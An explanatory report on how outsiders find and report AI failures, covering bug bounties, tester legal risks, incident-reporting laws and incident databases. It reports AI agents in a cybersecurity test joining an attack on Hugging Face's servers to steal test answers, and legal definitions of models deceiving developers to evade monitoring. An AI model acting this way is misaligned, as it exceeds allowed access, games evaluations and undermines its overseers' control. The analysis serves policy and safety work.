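Other bug bounty programmes received a surge of reports, many of them poor. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

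In March, Google began requiring better proof from people reporting certain flaws in its open-source software, such as an automated test that triggers the bug or a fix the project has already accepted (CSO Online, 2026). Some earlier reports had described real coding mistakes in places that no attacker could reach.

On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty programme, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Researchers can still report software supply chain problems and use Google's other bounties, and the company has promised an update in early 2027.

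The code-hosting site GitHub kept its bounty open but split it in July into a public programme and a new invitation-only one. The public programme pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while the invitation-only programme pays $1,000 for a low-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). A researcher can earn an invitation with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers to the public programme get up to four submissions to establish a track record.

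These are all software bounties, and none of the companies described a flood of complaints about what chatbots say. AI can also be good at finding bugs. Google's own PageBreak agent has found more than 500 cases of one common type of vulnerability in the company's web applications (Keverenge 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Curl had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication in late October. On 5 November an Anthropic scanning service, which the project had asked to join, sent it 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in one email, rating one medium and 44 low (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

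In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects advice from many people to ignore anything made with AI. He says that the reports he now gets are usually accurate, though much too wordy, and that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it.

Ending the payments may have reduced the number of false reports curl received. Bugcrowd was filling up with worthless submissions in the same month that curl's reports improved, and people who submit guesses in the hope of money have no reason to send them to a project that doesn't pay. But AI tools were also getting better quickly, which could explain the improvement, and one project is weak evidence.

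Google has cut some of its rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser to a tenth of what they were, although it expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid the year before (SecurityWeek). OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards and added a bonus for reports that include a reliable demonstration. Both policies make sense if AI has made it easy to find a possible flaw but it is still hard to prove that the flaw matters.

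### Ways to filter reports

Reputation systems are the most common filter. Bugcrowd and HackerOne track how often a person's past reports were valid, and McGregor and colleagues think such a system would have spared the DEF CON judges much of their work. These systems suit professional bug hunters, but a nurse who finds one serious flaw in her career has no record, though the four submissions GitHub allows would be plenty for her. AI developers could also accept other evidence of competence, such as a medical licence or a hospital's endorsement.

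A deposit would make bad reports expensive. Suppose a reporter pays d, loses it if the report is invalid, and otherwise gets it back along with a reward b. If q is the chance that the report is valid, submitting it pays only when

q × b > (1 − q) × d, or q > d/(b + d)

If the reward is $500 and submitters pay a $50 deposit that is refunded only for valid reports, they profit on average only when a report has a better than 9% chance of being valid. Someone who sends out hundreds of AI-generated guesses with a 2% success rate would lose an average of $39 on each.

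But q depends on the company's judgement as well as the reporter's care. A person who is sure that an answer is dangerous may not know whether the company will call it a flaw. The company would also profit from rejecting reports, unless it gave the lost deposits to charity or let someone else decide. Most wrong answers earn no reward, so a deposit for reporting them could only cost the reporter money. Deposits might work for security bounties, but they would be a bad way to get reports from clinicians.

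Limiting a bounty to invited testers is the most reliable way to reduce the number of reports. It also excludes nearly everyone who finds a failure by accident, and many of the known failures in medicine and law were found that way. Invitation-only bounties are best for dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, where a developer has reasons besides workload to know who is testing.

Automated checking is the most promising remedy for software, because a computer can run a test and see whether the program crashes. It lowers c directly, whereas the other filters mostly raise v or lower N. Part of this approach would carry over to AI, since a developer could automatically rerun a submitted prompt 50 times and measure how often the answer changes.

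The computer would still need a way to identify wrong answers. For some questions, a reporter could supply the correct answer, such as the standard dose of a drug. A second AI model could mark the answers first, but it might make the same error, so a specialist would have to review at least some of the results.

Curl's latest remedy, in place since 26 October, is to ask people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public and to keep only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, and hopes outsiders will help assess them and write the public notices. The risk is that an attacker reads a report before the fix is ready.

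That risk barely exists for many wrong answers, such as a faulty drug dose. AI developers could publish reports of these errors as they arrive and let other experts in the subject, such as pharmacists, confirm or reject them. Checking would still take time, but the developer's staff would not have to do all of it.

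## What the law protects and what it requires to be reported

People who join a bug bounty get permission to test and a chance of payment. Someone who tests an AI system without that permission could lose their account and, at least in theory, face a lawsuit or criminal charges. The law requires some developers to report serious failures to a government office, but this requirement doesn't cover most of the failures that outsiders find.

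### What a tester risks

A doctor who asks a chatbot an ordinary question and gets a dangerous answer has broken no rule. But she takes a risk if she investigates, because thorough testing can look like abuse. She might use a script to send the same question 200 times, open a second account to see whether the answer changes, or reword the question to get past a safeguard.

Terms of service often prohibit these methods. Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that companies can interpret bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" broadly enough to deter researchers. A company that thinks someone has broken its terms can close that person's account without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly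 threatening to close researchers' accounts.

Around the start of 2024, Midjourney suspended Reid Southen, a film artist who had shown that its image generator would produce near-copies of scenes from films. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site, though they were not testing an AI model.

Computer-misuse law is a more serious but less likely threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a company could argue that a tester who ignored its terms had no authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing under the act, and it may not cover testers looking for racial bias or bad medical advice,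 since neither is obviously a security problem. Cohen and Sherrets say that their employer, HackerOne, has urged the department to protect good-faith AI research too.

A tester could also face a claim under copyright law. US law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, and a company might claim that a jailbreak does this. HackerOne supported an exemption for AI research. The US Copyright Office recommended against one in October 2024, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the copyright rule. If that is right, an exemption would have done little to help a tester whose main worry is losing her account.

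Account bans are therefore a real risk. Testers also fear prosecution and lawsuits, but no such case over good-faith testing of a chatbot has become widely known. Companies have, however, accused people who exposed a failure of hacking. After The New York Times sued OpenAI with examples of articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had used prompts that broke its terms. OpenAI said this in its defence and did not bring a counterclaim over it. Such an accusation is harder for an individual, such as a nurse, to withstand than for a large newspaper.

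### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

In March 2024 Longpre and other researchers asked AI developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and within set rules. A company would promise not to sue testers who followed its disclosure rules (the legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for testing (the technical safe harbour). Universities or other trusted bodies could decide which researchers qualified, so that companies would not choose who tested their systems. A researcher who lost an account anyway would have a fair way to appeal.

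A tester needs protection from both legal threats and account closure. Even if a company promises not to sue her, an automated filter could close her account halfway through a test.

Klyman and colleagues made the argument to US policymakers that June. They pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but did not yet do the same for people studying AI safety. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, repeated the call within their wider proposal for reporting AI flaws.

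### What companies promise now

Companies' promises are strongest for security research. OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and invites them to report vulnerabilities. IBM (2025) defines the research it protects as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". That definition probably wouldn't cover a pharmacist checking a chatbot's advice on drug doses.

In January 2026, HackerOne published terms for AI research. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to exempt it from some restrictions in the terms of service. The company also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Authorisation matters because liability under computer-misuse law depends on whether the person had permission.

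HackerOne's AI research terms apply only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the vendor of an AI scribe adopts them but its product runs on another developer's model, a nurse who tests the scribe has a promise from the vendor but not from the model's developer. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers do not have to adopt the terms.

In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains a similar promise. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The promise holds only if the evaluators do not disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. It is part of the code's rules on systemic risks, such as help with building weapons or loss of control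 over a model, so it suits a research group that tests for those risks much better than a doctor who wants to check a model's advice about insulin.

### Why developers are cautious

Developers have a good reason not to protect everyone who claims to be a researcher. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent can claim to be testing the safeguards, and their prompts may be identical to a real tester's. If that claim were enough to keep an account open, attackers would make it too.

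Programme rules handle part of this by judging what the person does. HackerOne, for example, excludes research conducted for extortion and advises security researchers to ask before they try anything borderline. If the researcher and the company disagree about whether the work was in good faith, HackerOne's guidance refers them to common practice in security research but does not provide a neutral party to settle the dispute.

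The objection is strong for weapons and cyberattacks, where vetting testers makes sense, but much weaker for most of what domain experts look for. A test of drug doses or legal citations produces nothing an attacker would want, so a developer would risk little by promising not to ban those testers. The developer could still limit how many automated requests they send.

Even a generous promise from a developer would leave out many people who find failures. A doctor or reporter who has never heard of the programme may break its rules without knowing they exist. The promise also can't protect a doctor from her own hospital, or excuse her if she publishes a patient's details. US rules stop makers of certified patient-record software from using contracts to silence users about problems such as poor security, but an AI scribe sold separately may not be certified.

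### What developers must report

The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that require developers to report some AI failures. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring or in deciding who gets credit.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
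| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems; deployers have a related duty | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | National authorities | In practice, December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | January 1, 2026 |
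| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | January 1, 2027 |

The EU duties cover "serious incidents" that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. These include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act applies to developers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, including in the United States (consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, 2026).

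Article 55 sets no deadline in days for reporting. The code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, gives signatories 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act, whereas following an official EU standard would.

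Article 73 will have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. European Parliament Research gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

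California and New York cover much less. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four types of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk"
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
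- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

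The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025, then signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference for incident reports is New York's shorter deadline. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

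None of these laws makes the reports public. California and New York exempt them from public-records requests. Different EU bodies receive the reports made under Articles 55 and 73, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

### An attack that was not reportable

An attack by OpenAI's models tested SB 53 in 2026. The company had given a group of AI agents a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, essentially to steal the answers. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

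At a hearing on August 10, state official Jonathan Snow said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This fits the law's definitions. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The attack might have qualified only as deception of the developer, which would have required showing that the agents tricked OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

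The narrow scope was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and an office that receives only the gravest reports can give each one proper attention. But with a threshold of 50 casualties, officials may learn of a danger only after a disaster. The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the narrower version was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it that same August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

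### Whether an outsider can start the process

Members of the public and developers can both report critical safety incidents to California through a confidential online portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 requires the report to give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Outsiders often won't be able to provide the last two.

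The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review reports from the public. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the office's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027. That report will give anonymised totals for the incidents the office has reviewed, so reports from the public that it hasn't reviewed won't be counted. New York's law has the same arrangement, with a first annual report due in 2028.

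There is a case for letting officials choose which reports to take up. Each week, 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a million of them complained to a regulator, it would receive 230 reports a week about one subject and one product, and most would not meet the definition. But a small staff could sort that many, and the office could at least count the reports it sets aside and say what they were about.

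A message from an outsider can also start a developer's reporting deadline. In New York, the 72 hours will begin once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and a well-documented message could provide the necessary facts. Both states also require developers to publish a way to contact them, although neither requires them to reply.

Outsiders can check whether a developer meets some of its other duties without inside information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a model without the safeguards its framework required for high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). In September the group alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for newer models,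 including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group cannot take these allegations to court under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. New York's law also rules out private lawsuits over violations.

The EU gives outsiders a broader right. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the relevant national authority. The authority must take complaints into account when it decides what to investigate, but complainants have no right to a particular result. Article 85 also doesn't cover every failure, because a chatbot can give a terrible answer without its developer breaking the Act.

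The AI Office, not the national authorities, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Article 89 gives companies that build products on those models an explicit right to complain to it. The vendor of an AI scribe could use this right against the developer of the underlying model, but a hospital or patient using the scribe could not.

A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The AI Office may then demand documents or evaluate the model. Outsiders can't issue an alert, but they can send evidence to a panel member. A single case of bad advice to a patient would probably not be enough for an alert, but a pattern found by hospitals in several countries might be.

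Outsiders rarely have the evidence needed to show what went wrong inside an AI system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that developers and deployers keep records of an agent's activity and give them to investigators on request. These could include the agent's written reasoning and browser history, which public reports usually lack. A regulator with the power to demand such records could confirm an outsider's suspicion, provided the company had not already deleted them.

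### A dangerous answer about a drug dose

Suppose a woman with arthritis asks a general-purpose chatbot how often to take methotrexate. People with arthritis normally take this drug once a week, and taking it every day can be fatal. The chatbot tells her to take it daily. Nine days later she is in hospital with a dangerously low blood count. She recovers and shows her doctor the conversation.

California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report this. One person was seriously injured, but nobody stole the model's weights, lost control of the model or used it in an attack. The developer would have no duty to report even if the same answer had poisoned 60 people, because bad medical advice is not among the things a model must do for the harm to count as catastrophic. New York's law will give the same result when it takes effect. Rules on medical devices would probably not require a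 report either, because general chatbots mostly fall outside them.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act would probably apply if the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models. The woman suffered serious harm to her health, and the Act covers harm caused indirectly. Under the code of practice, the developer would have 15 days to report the incident after learning of its model's involvement, or 10 if she had died. The company might dispute that its model caused the harm, since the label on the bottle would have said to take the tablets weekly. Article 73 would not apply, because its rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force and a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

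If a pharmacist had corrected the mistake before the woman took an extra tablet, no developer would have to report it in any of these places, even though the chatbot would be just as likely to give the next patient the same answer.

The doctor could complain under Article 85, but she would have to identify a breach. The wrong dose is not necessarily a breach. Failing to report the injury might be, but the reports are confidential, so she could not tell whether the company had made one. Her most useful step would be to send the developer the conversation, the date and the diagnosis, with the patient's consent. In the EU, the company could not then easily say that it had not known about the injury, but in California it could still legally do nothing.

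## What incident databases record and what they miss

Reports that developers must file under EU, California and New York law stay confidential, so outsiders who want a record of AI failures have to use public incident databases. Editors or software build these mostly from news stories. Researchers commonly cite three general ones: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

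### From news story to entry

Anyone can send an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. An editor decides whether it describes an incident, which the database defines as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The editor then gives the event an ID and a summary, and labels the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Later articles about the same event go under the same ID. Editors do not check every factual claim themselves. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, with as many as 58 reports on a single incident.

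A small group of people submits most of the incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, so the record depends partly on what they read.

AIAAIC also takes submissions from anyone, and people review them. It includes controversies as well as incidents. One entry covers Adobe training its image generator on competitors' images.

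The OECD's monitor relies on software. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD. Language models label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software works in four-day windows, so it can count one event several times. If a newspaper reports a death involving a chatbot in March, the family sues in June, and the company settles in January, the monitor may record three incidents. An editor at the AI Incident Database would probably file all three stories under one ID.

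| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | Submissions, mostly news and trade reports | News articles that software collects |
| Who selects entries | Editors | Reviewers | Language models |
| Grouping | Editors attach reports to one incident ID | Each incident or controversy has its own ID | Software groups articles within four days |
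| Labels include | Developer, deployer, harmed parties | Developer, deployer, country, sector, technology | Country, type of AI task, type of harm |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 905 entries (May 2024) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) |

A study's findings can depend largely on which database it uses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

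### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings mention the kinds of harm the databases record.

They merged the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. A language model sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. It also sorted passages about AI from 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Its labels closely matched a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's filings from before and after the event. In 950 of these (50%), the company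 did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, already warned of that type of risk, so the researchers counted the incident as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. No Alphabet filing before or after the incident mentioned that type of harm.

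The matching favors companies, because a vague warning that AI may produce harmful content counts as disclosing the risk behind any incident of that type. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies still say almost nothing about harms to society at large, such as disinformation, and 98% of those incidents went undisclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. The pattern fits that explanation, but the study didn't measure what the harms cost companies.

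The study also found that companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), but it counted only those that a company acknowledged in an SEC filing. It did not count incidents that a company disclosed only elsewhere, such as in a blog post apology or a crash report to a road-safety regulator. The study also left out private companies, so it could not count OpenAI's detailed account of its flattering GPT-4o update.

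The figure doesn't show who first noticed each failure, so it doesn't follow that outsiders discovered the other 98%. An engineer may find a fault that the company never mentions to investors, and a customer may find one that the company then reports.

### Six filters

The study started from incidents that were already in the databases, and most failures probably never get that far. Isaak Mengesha and colleagues list six filters in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The AI scribe that leaves dosing schedules out of consultation notes shows how they work:

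- **Detection:** someone has to notice that a patient took the wrong dose.
- **Attribution:** someone has to realise that the scribe's note was the cause.
- **Recording:** the hospital has to write this down and keep the record.
- **Disclosure:** the record has to reach somebody who will report it, such as a journalist.
- **Capture:** an editor or a piece of software has to find that report.
- **Scope:** the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

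Nobody has measured how many events pass each filter, so the rates below are invented. They compare the scribe's error with a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media. Each rate applies only to the events that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | Shocking chatbot reply (invented rates) | Missing dosing schedule (invented rates) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 50% |
| Attribution | 95% | 40% |
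| Recording | 95% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 70% | 20% |
| Capture | 80% | 50% |
| Scope | 100% | 100% |
| Entries per 1,000 harmful events | 480 | 10 |

At these rates, a database would contain 48 times as many shocking replies as missing schedules, even if both caused harm equally often. A reader who judged by the entries alone would conclude that the scribe was hardly a problem.

Judging by these rates, hospital disclosure would probably add more entries than scanning more news, which misses events that nobody tells a journalist about. The number of entries would double from 10 to 20 if software captured every published story about scribes, and would rise to 50 if hospitals disclosed every case they had on record.

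Incident databases are unlikely to record harms that have no single date. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as one event. A chatbot giving one dangerous answer fits that definition, but a gradual decline in people's ability to think critically does not.

Charlotin's database of invented legal citations has fewer of these problems because a court ruling supports almost every entry. The general databases have no equivalent source. They also miss many failures that people post about, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues found when they searched X for misbehaving AI agents.

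### Why counts rise

The number of entries about a type of harm is the product of three quantities:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that become entries

The number of entries in an incident database can rise even as a product gets safer. Suppose entries about one kind of chatbot harm rise from 100 to 300 in a year. This could happen because people use chatbots three times as much. It could also happen if use tripled, newspapers became twice as likely to cover each case, and chatbots became half as dangerous per use (3 × 2 × ½ = 3).

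A database's methods can also change. The editors of the OECD's monitor used a different procedure before November 2024, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, so a jump around that date may not reflect a change in AI. Another OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which removes the effect of overall growth in AI news. But the share for privacy, for example, can fall just because journalists have become more interested in deepfakes.

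Mengesha and colleagues try to separate harm from exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. An analyst first states exactly which people or conversations are at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. If harm grew more slowly than exposure, harm per use fell.

If their entries are accurate, incident databases establish only the minimum harm that occurred. The main estimates come from other sources, such as surveys and company statistics. When these are too weak to support even a rough figure, the analyst should decline to answer. The group left two of its own examples, on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, unclassified.

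Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a source captures 1% of harms in both years, its totals are far too low but its trend is right. The trend becomes unreliable if that share changes, for example because a famous lawsuit makes journalists look for similar cases.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The group's main example is about conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and how that number changed between 2024 and 2025.

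A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some entries describe one person and others describe many, so the model also estimated how many harmful events each entry represented. Its estimates totaled two events for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Almost all of that increase came from two entries. One reported OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. OpenAI's figure counts people who may have been at risk, not people the chatbot harmed, and many of them may have received a good answer. A statistic like this can make a year look thousands of times worse than the year before, and companies that don't publish such statistics add nothing to the count.

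The OECD's monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The researchers' main estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The researchers then used OpenAI's published grades of how well different models responded to difficult conversations of this kind to estimate that responses were undesirable in 60% of cases until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to all chatbots, using an estimate of US users that grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

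| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Total harm grew, but the risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. The researchers ran simulations to account for uncertainty in their estimates. Exposure increased and harm per use fell in 59% of them, both increased in 10%, and the remaining 32% were inconclusive.

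Annual totals also don't show how quickly harmful responses per user fell. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 harmful responses a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, when they had seven times as many users.

The weakest part of the estimate is the fall from 60% to 8%, because it comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models on difficult conversations. Ordinary conversations may go differently, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much. Companion characters are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with them. The incident databases could help frame this question, but answering it required figures from a developer's internal evaluation.

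### Pooling reports about one system

A database of news events covers thousands of systems and usually has only a few entries about each. Dai and colleagues propose a narrower approach called aggregated individual reporting, in which people report their own experiences with one named system. An administrator decides in advance what sort of pattern would justify action, then pools the reports until one appears. For instance, a hospital could collect reports about its AI scribe and tell the vendor if errors in dosing schedules kept appearing.

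An incident database has to be deliberately designed to pool individual reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about banks and passes each one to the bank concerned, which must reply. Individual customers may get an answer this way. Academics have also found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from such patterns.

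Other projects have been more successful. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate number of them, especially to people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. A tool called FairFare pooled drivers' records of what ride-hailing companies paid them, and its statistics influenced legislation.

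Dai and colleagues know of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI. People might flood such a system with false complaints, or never hear of it. A developer that ran it could ignore or hide the results, while an outside group could publish them but might run out of money.

### Finding groups that report too often

Some failures mainly affect one group of people, which no individual report can reveal. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test to detect this. It flags a group if the group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the system's users, where β is a chosen threshold.

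Let s be the group's share of users and m its share of reports. Then

m/s = (group's harm rate ÷ average harm rate) × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

Suppose older women make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but 17.5% of the people who report unfair refusals by its software. Their share of reporters is 1.75 times their share of applicants. If they send at most 25% more reports per unfair refusal than the average applicant, they must be unfairly refused at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

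The conclusion depends on that 25%. If older women send twice as many reports per refusal, the same data mean they are refused at only 0.875 times the average rate, and the test would have flagged them wrongly. The opposite error is at least as worrying. A group that is refused twice as often as average but is half as likely to report each refusal will have a ratio of exactly 1, so the test will not flag it.

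The administrator also needs protection against bad luck, because someone who checks dozens of groups after every report will eventually see a chance pattern. One version of the test treats each report as a bet. Every group starts with a stake of 1. With a bet size λ between 0 and 1, the stake changes after each report:

- If the report comes from the group, multiply the stake by 1 + λ(1 − βs).
- If it comes from anyone else, multiply the stake by 1 − λβs.

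If the group's share of reports is no more than β times its share of users, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches a value K is at most 1/K. An administrator who watches 29 groups and accepts a 10% chance of at least one false alarm should therefore flag a group when its stake reaches 29/0.1 = 290.

In the loan example, with β at 1.75 and λ at 0.5, each report from an older woman multiplies the stake by 1.41, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.91. If older women sent 30% of the reports, the stake would typically reach 290 after about 145 reports. The published method adjusts λ as reports arrive to reach a decision faster.

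The 10% guarantee covers only false alarms about who reports. To draw conclusions about who is harmed, the administrator has to assume a limit on how much groups differ in their readiness to report, and the reports don't show how much they differ. The administrator also has to know each group's share of users. The basic version of the test assumes that reports arrive independently and that the mix of people sending them stays the same.

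Real reports can badly violate these assumptions. In the hospital study of an AI scribe, one doctor wrote nearly a third of the comments, so a test that compared specialties might have flagged that doctor's specialty only because that doctor commented so often.

Dai and colleagues simulated unequal reporting using US mortgage data from 2019. They counted a lender's refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt, and they looked for this harm in 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In one version, people with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal. In another, people with poor finances were the most likely to report, so many reports described refusals that did not count as harm.

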